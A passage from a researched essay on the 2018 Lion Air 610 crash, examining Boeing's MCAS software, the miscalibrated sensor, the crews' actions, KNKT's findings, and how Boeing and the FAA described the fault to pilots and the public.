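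Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, experienced the fault in a Boeing simulator. The Eno Center for Transportation, a transport policy institute, reported from a June 2019 hearing that he found it "quite disconcerting" even though he had been told what the aircraft would do. He explained that pilots instinctively silence an alarm before doing anything else, but the crew could not silence the stick shaker.

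### Why the manual left MCAS out

Boeing relied on pilots to recognise the fault quickly, yet it removed MCAS from their manual. Its training goal helps explain the removal.

The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who move from one version of an aircraft to another. Level A may only require reading some highlighted pages, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which a computer course can satisfy. In May 2013 Teal sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues, including how to keep the training to 16 hours or less of Level B. One concern was a change to the autopilot that MCAS had made necessary.

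That same month, someone wrote in a Boeing database that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", since manuals and training would have to change, and suggested dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as "revised speed trim". Boeing points out that the team decided to keep the name, and that its staff repeatedly described MCAS to regulators as new. The House Committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from the FAA, but says Boeing played the software down. The team's plan to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim supports this.

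At 8:00 on the morning of 30 March 2016, Teal and Leverkuhn approved the more powerful MCAS, which could also act at low speeds. At 11:16 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA to ask it to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Teal and Leverkuhn both said that someone should have told Forkner's team, but neither was certain that anyone had.

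Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that the manual was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, not to teach them the details of its systems. There is a reasonable case for this, since a pilot can switch off the stabilizer motor without knowing which software is controlling it.

A pilot needs to know that the trim wheel's movement is abnormal, but the older speed trim system also turns the wheel by itself. KNKT concluded that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim. The engineer who asked about the hazard rating in 2012 was thinking of pilots who had some training in MCAS or knew about it. After March 2016, Boeing still relied on pilots to recognise MCAS's movements quickly, although most of them no longer had any way to learn about the system.

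### A familiar emergency or a new one

Boeing's main defence was that pilots already knew what to do, because an MCAS fault would look like a runaway stabilizer. In 2019 it told the NTSB that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column. It said they could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches, and that if the nose-down trim continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it. Boeing executives had made a similar argument to American Airlines pilots in November 2018.

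The FAA relied on this reasoning after the first crash. Its emergency directive told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure if a bad sensor reading caused unwanted trim, as AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) reports that Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later told Congress the agency had believed the directive was enough. The FAA's December 2018 risk estimate assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond in time.

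The defence has some support. The cutout switches did stop MCAS on 28 October 2018, and Babbitt still described the fault as runaway stabilizer trim despite the noise in the simulator.

Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automated systems, answered that the cues were different. Endsley testified for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society at the same December 2019 U.S. House hearing as Cox, and said a three-second reaction would require "a well-recognized cue for a well-trained procedure". The MAX crews had not had one.

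In a classic runaway stabilizer, the stabilizer suddenly starts moving and keeps going towards its limit, whereas MCAS kept stopping and restarting. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that these interruptions made the fault harder to recognise as a runaway. A runaway also does not normally set off the stick shaker or produce conflicting speed and altitude readings.

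In written testimony titled *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, Endsley (2019) argued that the alerts led the crews away from the trim problem. The speed and altitude warnings pointed to separate checklists, one of which occupied the Lion Air first officer. The display did not show that MCAS was active or that its sensor was wrong. Endsley concluded that all four of Boeing's assumptions about pilots had proved unwarranted.

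Endsley also cited a NASA study in which pilots responded correctly to 86 percent of "textbook" emergencies, which they had trained for thoroughly, and to 7 percent of those they had not. These figures cover many kinds of emergency, so they do not give the odds of surviving an MCAS fault, but they show why it mattered how the fault was classified. Boeing had treated it as a textbook emergency because the textbook response would stop it. For pilots who had never heard of MCAS and had never practised with all the alerts at once, it was much closer to an emergency they had not trained for.

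The crew of 28 October found the right response, but only after several activations and with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. Their flight is good evidence that the procedure worked, but it gives little reason to think that two pilots would think of it in four seconds.

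## What pointed to the crew and mechanics, and what pointed to the design

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 made mistakes, mechanics missed a bad sensor, and Boeing's software turned that sensor's false reading into a dive. By the end of November 2018, the public had some evidence for each of these explanations, but much of what would later strengthen or weaken them was still missing. Boeing and the FAA already suspected the software.

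### What the public knew in November 2018

KNKT's preliminary report covered the crash of flight 610 and the same aircraft's flight the evening before. Pilots had logged faulty speed or altitude readings on four flights in three days. After three of those flights, a mechanic in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor and recorded that it passed the installation test. On the evening flight, the crew stopped the automatic trim with the cutout switches and landed. On flight 610, the new sensor's reading differed from the right-hand sensor's by about 20 degrees, and the automatic trim and the pilots' corrections alternated until the recording stopped.

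The text did not name MCAS, though KNKT attached Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's emergency directive. Its main criticism was that the crew of the evening flight should not have continued, because a stick shaker that ran from takeoff onwards made the aircraft unairworthy. KNKT recommended that Lion Air make sure its captains followed the company manual on this point. Its only other recommendation was about paperwork, because the weight and balance sheet listed five flight attendants when six were on board.

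KNKT also listed what Lion Air had done since the crash. On the day itself, before divers had recovered the flight data recorder, the airline told its 737 pilots to review several procedures, including those for unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer. Four days later it told them to describe faults more fully in the maintenance log, and told its maintenance company, Batam Aero Technic, to follow up repeated faults until it had fixed them. These were sensible steps for an airline that could not rewrite Boeing's software, but to an outsider they also read like a list of things Lion Air had been doing badly.

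In November the public did not yet have the cockpit voice recording, the pilots' training records or the history of the replacement sensor. KNKT had not mentioned that a third pilot was in the cockpit on the evening flight. The public was also unaware that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet.

### How a bad sensor reached the aircraft

The trouble began with a different sensor. On 26 October, on a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia, the speed and altitude readings disappeared from the captain's display. Mechanics ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased the fault messages, but the problem kept returning. In Manado, a mechanic skipped a wiring check because of rain and the risk of lightning. The pilots asked for more to be done, and the mechanic suggested dealing with the problem in Denpasar.

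The mechanic in Denpasar correctly suspected the left angle-of-attack sensor. When investigators examined it that December, they found a break in the wiring of one of its coils, which worked only above about 60°C. The aircraft's computers had recognised the failure, treated the sensor's signal as invalid and removed the affected readings from the captain's display. The replacement sensor sent a signal that looked valid but was wrong by 21 degrees.

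The replacement sensor came from a Boeing 737-900ER flown by Malindo Air of Malaysia. In autumn 2017 Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had fitted the sensor with a new vane, calibrated it and approved it for use. To calibrate this type of sensor, a technician locks the vane at zero and adjusts two resolvers, internal devices that turn the vane's position into electrical signals. Xtra used a measuring instrument with a switch for "relative" readings, which subtract a fixed offset from the true angle. The sensor maker's manual specified an instrument without this switch but allowed equivalents, and the local FAA office had accepted Xtra's.

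In December 2018, investigators went to Xtra and tried to reproduce the error on another sensor. With the switch on "relative", they gave both resolvers the same error of 25 degrees, and the sensor passed every test in the manual. The size of such an error is essentially random, so 21 degrees was as possible as 25. This is good evidence of how the miscalibration could have happened, but it is indirect because divers never found the sensor from flight 610.

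The mechanic in Denpasar had a chance to catch the error. The recommended test fixture was not available there, so the manual called for moving the vane by hand to its top, middle and bottom positions and reading the angle on a computer at each. On 15 November 2018, Boeing and the NTSB tried this check on a sensor deliberately set about 33 degrees off. With the vane in the middle, the computer showed −31.9 degrees, when the manual allowed at most 5 degrees either way. The check should also have exposed an error of 21 degrees.

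The Denpasar mechanic had not written down any of the angles. He gave investigators photographs that he said he had taken during the work. According to KNKT's final report, the clock in a picture of the captain's display showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and the pictures of the test readings came from a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish that he had done the test properly, but it did not find that he had skipped it. This is the strongest evidence against the mechanics, and none of it was in the November report.

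### The evening flight

The captain who flew from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October had discussed the new sensor with the mechanic and mentioned it in his briefing. An off-duty first officer from the Lion Air group, qualified on the MAX, was in the cockpit jump seat.

The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground. At about 400 feet the captain saw a warning that the two speed readings disagreed. He handed the controls to the first officer, compared both displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own display was wrong. KNKT thought he might have handed over so quickly because he knew about the earlier faults and the sensor replacement.

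While the captain was looking down for the checklist handbook, the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the control column was heavy. The captain told him to trim the nose up and made an urgency call to air traffic control. The captain then noticed that the trim moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After three of these movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain set the trim switches to cutout about two minutes and twenty seconds after the urgency call.

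After one failed attempt to restore power to the trim, he left it off and the crew flew on to Jakarta. The stick shaker rattled for about 96 minutes in all, and the captain later recalled a sense of panic and difficulty communicating over the noise.

This flight supports the case against the crew of flight 610. Its pilots worked for the same airline and flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor, and they had never heard of MCAS either. They used a procedure that every 737 pilot was supposed to know, and it worked.

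The details of the comparison are less damning to the flight 610 crew. The evening captain knew before takeoff that the left sensor was new, which gave him a reason to distrust his own display. His crew had a third person with no flying duties, who noticed the dive when the captain was looking elsewhere. On flight 610, the first officer was reading a checklist and working the radio. The captain did not ask for help until nearly eight minutes after takeoff, when he sent for an engineer travelling on the flight. Just over half a minute later he asked someone to "look what happened". The evening crew also needed minutes to deal with the problem, although Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would need only seconds.

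The evening flight also supports the case against the design. Because of a false reading from one sensor, MCAS had pushed an airliner with 182 passengers towards the ground until the pilot flying it could no longer hold the column. Indonesian rules list difficulty controlling an aircraft after a system failure as an example of a serious incident, which an airline must report to KNKT by the quickest means available. If the right people had learned of the flight that night, they would have had a warning about MCAS before anyone died.

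The captain's decisions helped prevent that. He continued to Jakarta because none of the three checklists he had completed included an instruction to land at the nearest airport. Boeing had records of 27 flights on 737s with stick-shaker warnings between 2001 and 2018. The crew turned back in 18 of them, diverted in three and continued in five, including this one. KNKT called the decision to continue with both a stick-shaker warning and a runaway stabilizer "highly unusual".

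After landing, the captain logged the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its feel. He did not log the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of the other faults, or the use of the cutout switches, which the crew had returned to normal. In a separate electronic report to the airline, he wrote that the speed trim system, the older system that MCAS resembled, was "running to the wrong direction". He suspected that the difference in speed readings was the cause. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

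### The alert that most aircraft lacked

The mechanic on duty in Jakarta that night followed up the faults in the log. He flushed the left-hand units that measure air pressure for the speed and altitude readings, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. He left out a leak test that the manual required, but KNKT found that even the full procedures for speed and altitude disagreements would not have solved the problem. Those procedures called for a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensor, but the sensor was miscalibrated, and a visual inspection can't detect that.

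An "AOA DISAGREE" message could have helped him identify the problem. It was supposed to appear on both pilots' displays in flight when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on new aircraft of the previous 737 generation since 2006, and the certified design of the MAX included it.

In 2017, within months of the first deliveries, Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The display software, which another company had written for Boeing, activated the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 percent of airlines had bought it, which left over 80 percent of the fleet without a working alert. Lion Air had not bought it. Boeing decided that the problem did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a software update in 2020. After the Lion Air crash,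 a Boeing safety review board reached the same conclusion, though the company brought the update forward.

Boeing regarded the alert as supplementary information. The alert's checklist warned pilots that speed and altitude readings might be wrong but gave them no steps to take, so the crew of flight 610 would not have found an instruction there to switch off the trim. The alert might have helped the mechanics more. KNKT reasoned that the evening captain, who logged the other messages on his display, would most likely have logged this alert too. The mechanic would then have followed a procedure that included checking the sensor's angle, and would have found the error.

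That chain is plausible but not certain. At one point, KNKT describes the alert's procedure as a search for related faults stored in the aircraft's computer, and a sensor whose signal looked valid might not have left any. Still, a mechanic who read "AOA DISAGREE" in the log, beneath an entry about a new angle-of-attack sensor, would have had an obvious reason to check that sensor. Boeing's mistake therefore weakens the case against the Jakarta mechanic, but not the case against the Denpasar mechanic, because the alert worked only in flight.

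### KNKT's nine contributing factors

In October 2019, KNKT listed nine contributing factors. In shortened form, they were:

1. Boeing and the FAA relied on assumptions about how pilots respond to malfunctions. The assumptions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.
2. Because of those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the alerts that a fault could set off, they accepted a design that relied on one sensor.
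3. MCAS was vulnerable to a false reading from that sensor.
4. Flight manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for pilots to respond.
5. The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work, so the evening crew could not report it and mechanics could not use it.
6. The repair shop miscalibrated the replacement sensor and did not notice.
7. KNKT could not establish that the mechanic had tested the sensor properly on installation, and the error went unnoticed.
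8. The evening crew did not log the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer checklist, so neither the Jakarta mechanics nor the next pilots knew about them.
9. The crew of flight 610 did not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls effectively. KNKT put this down to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in manual flying, use of checklists and communication, which instructors had already noted in training.

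Five of the nine factors concern the design, its certification or what Boeing told pilots. But KNKT did not rank the factors, and splitting or combining them differently would change the count. According to Molloy, the KNKT investigator Nurcahyo Utomo told reporters that "The nine factors have to happen together" and that the flight would not have crashed if any one had been absent. His claim is stronger than KNKT's definition of a factor, which requires only that removing it would make an accident less likely or less severe. It also implies that the missing log entry was as necessary to the crash as MCAS.

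DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) named design flaws in its headline, but named a malfunctioning sensor and poorly trained pilots in the summary directly beneath.

The table shows how the main evidence bears on each of the three explanations. "Crew" means the pilots of flight 610, and a dash means the evidence has little bearing.

| Evidence | Public by end of November 2018? | Crew | Maintenance | Design |
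|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evening crew switched off the trim and landed | Yes | Supports | – | Supports and weakens |
| A third pilot had helped them | No | Weakens | – | Supports |
| Sensor-related faults kept returning after repairs | Yes | – | Supports | – |
| A proper installation check would have exposed the bad sensor | No | – | Supports | – |
| One false reading could trigger repeated nose-down trim | Yes | – | – | Supports |
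| The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS | Yes | Weakens | – | Supports |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on most aircraft | No | – | Weakens | Supports |
| Instructors had noted the first officer's weaknesses | No | Supports | – | – |

### The case against the pilots

*What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* (Langewiesche, 2019) is the best-known argument for holding the pilots responsible. It appeared in the New York Times Magazine in September 2019, six months after the second crash, and argued that the decisions of the four pilots on the two flights did more to cause the deaths than the failure of one component. Langewiesche, a journalist and experienced pilot, wrote that automation had made flying safe enough for cheap air travel to spread around the world, and that airlines had then hired many pilots of very uneven ability, some of whom could not cope when the technology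 failed.

The Independent quotes him as calling the two flights "a textbook failure of airmanship", meaning the skill and judgement needed to fly an aircraft well. In his view, the crews had faced a variant of a simple runaway trim in broad daylight, failed to work it out, and flown too fast at low altitude without reducing power. He also put some blame on Boeing, writing that it had left MCAS out of the manuals because it believed the system was harmless even if it malfunctioned.

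Albright makes the case against the Lion Air crew in more detail. After takeoff the stick shaker was going off and the speed readings conflicted, but the aircraft was flyable. The two speeds were only about 12 knots apart, so both were roughly right and the stick shaker was evidently wrong. The crew could have reduced power, left the flaps out and returned to land, and MCAS would never have activated.

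Simulator sessions that the investigators ran in December 2018 support this. In one exercise, the crew kept the flaps at their takeoff setting, completed the checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes, and returned to Jakarta. KNKT reported that they had no significant difficulty. The accident crew did not know that the flaps mattered, but a crew with a continuous stick shaker and unreliable instruments has good reasons to leave the aircraft as it is and land.

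KNKT's account of how the crew used the checklists is also unflattering. At 6:21:37 the captain asked the first officer to carry out the "memory items" for unreliable airspeed, the opening steps that pilots must know by heart. The first officer did not do so. Later he asked which items the captain meant and said he could not find the checklist, which was listed second in the index on the handbook's cover. He began reading it three minutes and forty seconds after the captain's first request. Albright adds that those steps were the captain's job because he was the pilot flying. To Albright, the captain's request suggests that he did not know the steps or was flustered.

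Instructors had seen similar problems before. The first officer failed a simulator check in 2013. In later years, instructors noted that he had misidentified a checklist, had trouble controlling the aircraft by hand and misunderstood how to recover from a stall. The captain passed all his checks, though examiners twice commented on his teamwork or communication.

Albright says the two men had "so little experience" and blames Lion Air for hiring and training cheaply. But according to the records, the captain had flown more than 6,000 hours and the first officer more than 5,000, most of them on 737s. The criticism of the first officer's ability is better supported, because the same weaknesses appeared in his records and on his last flight.

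### The reply from Sullenberger and others

Sullenberger (2019), the Hudson River pilot, answered Langewiesche in the same magazine with *Letter to the Editor*. He agreed that pilots must be able to master their aircraft at all times, and that poor training and inexperience are problems worldwide. But he called MCAS a "death trap" that neither Boeing nor the FAA should have approved. He had recreated both accident flights several times in a full-motion MAX simulator. He wrote that the crews first faced confusing speed and altitude readings, which masked MCAS, rather than a classic runaway stabilizer.

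This reply addresses the weakest point in Langewiesche's argument. Switching off a runaway trim is simple, but the crew of flight 610 first had to work out that the trim was the problem.

Several aviation writers also disagreed with Langewiesche. Plane & Pilot's *Going Direct* objected that Boeing had concealed MCAS and that experienced pilots had also struggled with the malfunction. Negroni (2019), in *Irony of Pilot Laying Blame On Pilots in Boeing 737 Max Disasters*, accused him of mixing known facts with "pilot-bashing and Western superiority". Sullenberger had already told a congressional hearing in June that he doubted any American pilots had practised this malfunction before the crashes (Fortune, *Capt. ‘Sully’ Sullenberger Slams Boeing for Inadequate Pilot Training*, 2019). If so, Lion Air's pilots were not the only ones unprepared for it.

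The magazine Flying, to which Langewiesche had once contributed, sided with Sullenberger for a more general reason. Its writer argued that nobody can predict how people will react to a series of cockpit emergencies, so Boeing and the FAA had a duty to allow for pilots' limitations. How pilots actually behave is a better test of a design than what good pilots ought to do, which was the standard Langewiesche applied to the crews. Boeing had sold the MAX to airlines around the world, including 11 aircraft to Lion Air, and could not choose who would fly them. Even Albright, who thinks the crew could have survived, calls it "foolhardy" to let MCAS control the nose based on a single sensor.

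### Whether better flying would have saved the aircraft, and what threatened the next flight

Much of this dispute confuses two questions. One is whether better flying would have saved flight 610, and it almost certainly would have. The cutout switches had worked the evening before, and the captain's trimming kept flight 610 in the air until he handed over the controls. Less than a minute before the handover, a controller had told the crew to prepare to land. If the captain had kept the controls, or had told the first officer how much nose-up trim he was using, they might well have reached the runway.

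The causes also differed in whether they could bring down another aircraft. The pilots of flight 610 were dead and their sensor was at the bottom of the sea, so neither could cause another crash. Xtra might have miscalibrated other sensors, and on 11 November Lion Air's maintenance company carried out the installation test on all the airline's remaining MAX aircraft. But a bird or a jetway could damage a sensor on any airline's aircraft. On the Ethiopian flight, both sensors gave normal readings during the takeoff run and the left one went wrong only in the air, so no installation test or log entry would have revealed the fault beforehand.

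MCAS was on every MAX, and until Boeing changed it, one false sensor reading could activate it. Better training could reduce the danger, since a crew that recognised the problem could stop MCAS. But whichever two pilots were flying would have to do so every time a sensor failed.

In November 2018, it was hard to judge how often crews would fail to control the fault. Only two crews were known to have met it on a MAX, and one landed safely while the other crashed. If just one crew in a hundred would have lost control, the chance of at least one crash in the first two encounters would have been about 2 percent (1 − 0.99²). Two flights are too few to give a reliable rate, and neither crew had the warning that Boeing and the FAA sent out afterwards, but the two flights did not suggest that failure was rare. The safe landing was reassuring only if the crash was ignored or blamed on unusually bad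 pilots.

Boeing eventually redesigned MCAS without needing to settle how much the crew or mechanics were to blame. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. In its statement on KNKT's final report, Boeing said these changes would prevent the conditions of the accident "from ever happening again".

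## What Boeing and the FAA told pilots and the public

Within nine days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had given 737 MAX pilots a written description of what MCAS could do to their aircraft, without naming the system. Boeing gave airlines the name three days later. At the end of November, it published a statement on the crash that again left out MCAS and focused on Lion Air's maintenance and whether the crew had used the right checklist. None of these messages directly accused the pilots of causing the crash, so whether they implied blame has to be judged from what Boeing and the FAA chose to include and leave out.

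### The bulletin and the directive

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for the pilots' operations manual. Its stated purpose was to emphasise the runaway stabilizer checklist. Boeing wrote that, according to Indonesian investigators, flight 610 had experienced false angle-of-attack data, and directed crews to "existing procedures" for that failure.

Boeing described the fault's ten-second nose-down movements, which restarted five seconds after pilots released the trim switches, and wrote that the cycle would continue until pilots used both cutout switches. It also listed nine possible signs of a bad sensor, including the stick shaker, a heavier control column and warnings that the speed or altitude readings disagreed.

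The House Transportation Committee faults Boeing for not telling crews that several alerts could appear at once and overwhelm them. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Boeing did write that a bad sensor could cause "some or all" of the nine signs. But the company did not explain how hard it might be to identify the trim problem among them. The committee cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen, who concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after a startling event.

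Boeing also wrote in the list that the AOA DISAGREE alert would appear only "if the AOA indicator option is installed". An airline without the option could have inferred from this that its alert did not work.

Boeing publicly presented the bulletin as routine, saying in World Airline News' *Boeing statement on MAX 8 Operations Manual Bulletin* (2018) that it issues such notices "as part of its usual processes". The FAA treated the matter more seriously and made the instructions binding with an emergency directive on 7 November. According to Insurance Journal's *New Clues to Lion Air 737 Max Crash Revealed* (2018), airlines had three days to update their manuals, and the FAA said it might take further action depending on the investigation.

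The FAA warned in the directive that the fault could end in a crash, but it mentioned neither MCAS nor Lion Air. Readers of the two documents learned that a bad sensor could make the trim move when it shouldn't, and that pilots already had a checklist for this. Because they weren't told that Boeing had added a new system to the MAX and that this system was moving the trim, the fault looked like a familiar emergency with an unusual cause.

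Two days after the directive, The Points Guy's *Lion Air Crash* (2018) described the remedy as essentially "telling pilots to react better". Christine Negroni, the aviation writer who later criticised Langewiesche, told the site that pilots would need time to work out what was wrong. American Airlines and Southwest said that their existing procedures covered the problem, and both kept flying the aircraft.

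### Why the FAA deleted the name

The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the directive. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that an FAA manager had told engineers at the last minute to remove the only mention of it. Dickson, who later headed the agency, confirmed the deletion in written answers to Congress.

Dickson gave three reasons: the role of MCAS in the crash was unclear at the time, a name that was not in the pilots' documents might confuse a crew in an emergency, and the FAA wanted crews to concentrate on recognising a runaway stabilizer "instead of attempting to troubleshoot MCAS".

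The claim of uncertainty is hard to reconcile with another of Dickson's answers. He wrote that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent fix was a design change to address MCAS. The agency had not yet made a final finding on the cause of the crash, but it knew enough about MCAS to want it changed.

The worry about confusion is more reasonable, since a pilot struggling to hold the nose up needs to find the cutout switches and doesn't need to know the software's name. But pilots read directives on the ground, where they have time to learn a new term, and this one was new to them only because Boeing and the FAA had kept it out of the manual.

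Mica Endsley, the human-factors expert who testified at the December 2019 hearing, told the committee in written answers that the directive had left pilots with an "insufficient mental model" of MCAS. She thought the long list of symptoms was not specific enough to identify an MCAS fault. She considered the FAA's failure to require any training more important.

The deletion probably did little to cause the second crash. Airlines learned the name three days later, four months before the Ethiopian flight, and the Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. The deletion had more effect on how people understood the first crash. Without the name, the FAA's directive read like a reminder of something pilots were already supposed to know, rather than an announcement that new software could fly an airliner into the ground.

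### The message that named MCAS

On 10 November Boeing sent its 737 customers a message with the subject line "Multi-Modal Stall Warning and Pitch Augmentation Operation". In it, Boeing explained when MCAS activates, how fast and how far it moves the stabilizer, and that it can do so repeatedly. Boeing wrote that many operators had asked for this information, and did not mention the Lion Air crash. According to the House Transportation Committee, the vast majority of MAX crews and airlines learned from this message that MCAS existed.

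The news reached the press within two days. On 12 November the Seattle Times reported that nobody had told US pilots about the new system. The next day the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Boeing Withheld Information on 737 Model". On 14 November the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung asked in a headline what happens if the on-board computer does "dangerous nonsense".

Pilots at American and Southwest complained that month that they had not received all the information about MCAS. At a hearing published as *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), House Transportation Committee chair Peter DeFazio later said pilots had asked him how they could be the backup "if we don't know something is going to take over our plane".

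In mid-November, much of the coverage was about what Boeing had built and failed to disclose. It was not yet focused on the Lion Air crew, and Boeing's next statements were partly an attempt to answer the criticism.

### Muilenburg's defence

In a television interview on 13 November, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said, "The bottom line here is the 737 MAX is safe," according to Fox Business' *Boeing CEO*. Asked about the crash, he acknowledged signs of a false angle-of-attack signal, but said that the airplane could cope with such a signal and that "we have the procedures in place". Those procedures were the main protection against a false signal, and they depended on the pilots.

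On 19 November Muilenburg wrote to employees that it was "simply untrue" that Boeing had intentionally withheld information from customers. He said the flight crew operations manual described "the relevant function", as the Los Angeles Times (2018) and The Air Current reported. Boeing also cancelled a call with airlines about the MAX planned for the following day.

US senators Udall and Blumenthal later challenged this account in a letter to Muilenburg, pointing out that Boeing's original MAX 8 manual ran to more than 1,600 pages and named MCAS only once, in the list of abbreviations. Muilenburg may have been thinking of the manual's runaway stabilizer checklist, which gave instructions for stopping the trim but did not mention software that could force the nose down. But he was answering reports that Boeing had kept quiet about that software, according to AIN's *Boeing CEO Blasts Media in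 Internal Memo on Crash Response* (2018).

Boeing's internal assessment was more worrying than what Muilenburg said publicly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, described it in a 2022 order. Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, summarises the order. In November 2018 Boeing's Safety Review Board concluded that MCAS presented an "airplane safety issue" that needed correcting. The board was concerned that repeated activations created a high workload for the crew, who might have little time before the aircraft became unrecoverable. In mid-November Boeing's engineers decided that the company should redesign MCAS but that airlines could keep flying the MAX in the meantime. Muilenburg and other senior executives learned of the board's conclusions around the same time.

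### What Boeing told the American Airlines pilots

On 27 November Boeing officials met representatives of the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines' 15,000 pilots, at its headquarters in Fort Worth, Texas. Someone recorded the meeting, and the House Transportation Committee obtained a draft transcript.

A Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software in the flight control system" that changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The committee calls this technically accurate but misleading. The official's account of what MCAS was for was close to the FAA's, but the size of the program didn't matter to pilots, because MCAS could move the whole stabilizer.

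The officials also disputed reports that MCAS had a "single-point failure", meaning that one broken part could make it fail. They argued that the crew served as the backup. An official explained that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system", then said, "So rightly or wrongly, that was the design criteria."

This was an honest account of how Boeing had designed MCAS and the clearest statement of the assumption behind the safety assessment. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the training. The official replied, in effect, that this did not matter because pilots should respond to runaway trim the same way whatever the cause. One of the union's representatives objected that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane", and that nobody else did either.

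Boeing told the union that it was considering several changes, including one that would stop MCAS from activating repeatedly. An official expected the company to finish in "maybe six weeks-ish", which would have been early January 2019. Airlines were still flying with the original software when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, fifteen weeks after the meeting.

The estimate would have made the interim risk seem small, because relying on a checklist for six weeks is easier to defend than for six months. Boeing gave the pilots no sign that the work might take that long. The official seems to have cared about the danger. He told the pilots that the worst thing that could happen was a tragedy like this one, and "the even worse thing would be another one". Daniel Carey, the union's president, thanked the visitors for being candid.

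### What Boeing told everyone else that day

KNKT published its preliminary report on the same day as the union meeting (28 November in Jakarta), and Boeing responded with a long public statement. At the meeting in Fort Worth, Boeing officials discussed MCAS by name and said a fix was coming, but Boeing mentioned neither in the public statement.

According to the SEC's order, some early drafts of the statement mentioned that Boeing was working with the FAA to speed up a software update for MCAS. Boeing's share price had fallen by more than 11 percent by 20 November, and Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was playing too much defence and needed to "start playing some offense". After reading a draft of the accident report, he told staff to add some of its facts to the statement and suggested removing the mention of the software update.

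The full text appears in World Airline News' *Boeing statement on Lion Air flight 610 preliminary report* (2018). After offering condolences, Boeing assured travellers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". It then went through the accident report, choosing these points:

- The speed and altitude problems had continued from flight to flight despite repairs.
- KNKT's report contained no records of how mechanics had installed or calibrated the replacement sensor, and did not say whether it was new or refurbished.
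- The crew of 28 October had switched off the electric trim within minutes and carried on by hand. The captain had not recorded the runaway stabilizer checklist in the maintenance log.
- The next crew had met the same automatic nose-down trim and had repeatedly trimmed the nose back up. Unlike for the earlier flight, the report "does not state whether the pilots performed the runaway stabilizer procedure".

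These were reasonable points to raise, especially the question about calibration, because KNKT later found that the repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. Boeing also disclosed that the false angle-of-attack data and the automatic trim had occurred on flight 610.

What Boeing included and left out still made the difference between the two crews look more like a difference in competence. Boeing said that one crew had completed the correct checklist and landed, then pointed out that nobody had reported the other crew completing it. It described the rest of the evening flight as "uneventful" but did not mention that the stick shaker had been going off since takeoff. It wrote only of "automatic nose down trim", and did not say that its own new software was responsible or that the pilots had never heard of it.

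Journalists noticed the emphasis. FlightGlobal called it "an unusual move" for a manufacturer to issue such a detailed statement. The Associated Press wrote that Boeing had "played up the possibility of pilot error", in a story Courthouse News published as *Report Faults Safety Failures, Defects in Lion Air Crash* (2018). Fox Business ran another AP report, *The Latest* (2018), with a headline that Boeing had cited "airline error". At KNKT's news conference, the investigator Ony Suryo Wibowo had raised a different problem, asking which malfunction the crew should deal with first if several occur at once.

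Boeing had shown drafts of the statement to the FAA and the NTSB. After it came out, a senior NTSB official complained to Boeing that the statement was "not appropriate" because it left out some facts and highlighted others to lead readers to Boeing's conclusion. Boeing's share price rose 4.8 percent after the release.

The SEC (2022) also found that Boeing's statement selectively highlighted facts that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance, while failing to disclose the safety issue and the redesign. The SEC found negligence, and Boeing and Muilenburg settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence. The drafts show that Boeing had a sentence about the software update and decided to publish the statement without it.

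### More reassurance, and the "one-off" briefing

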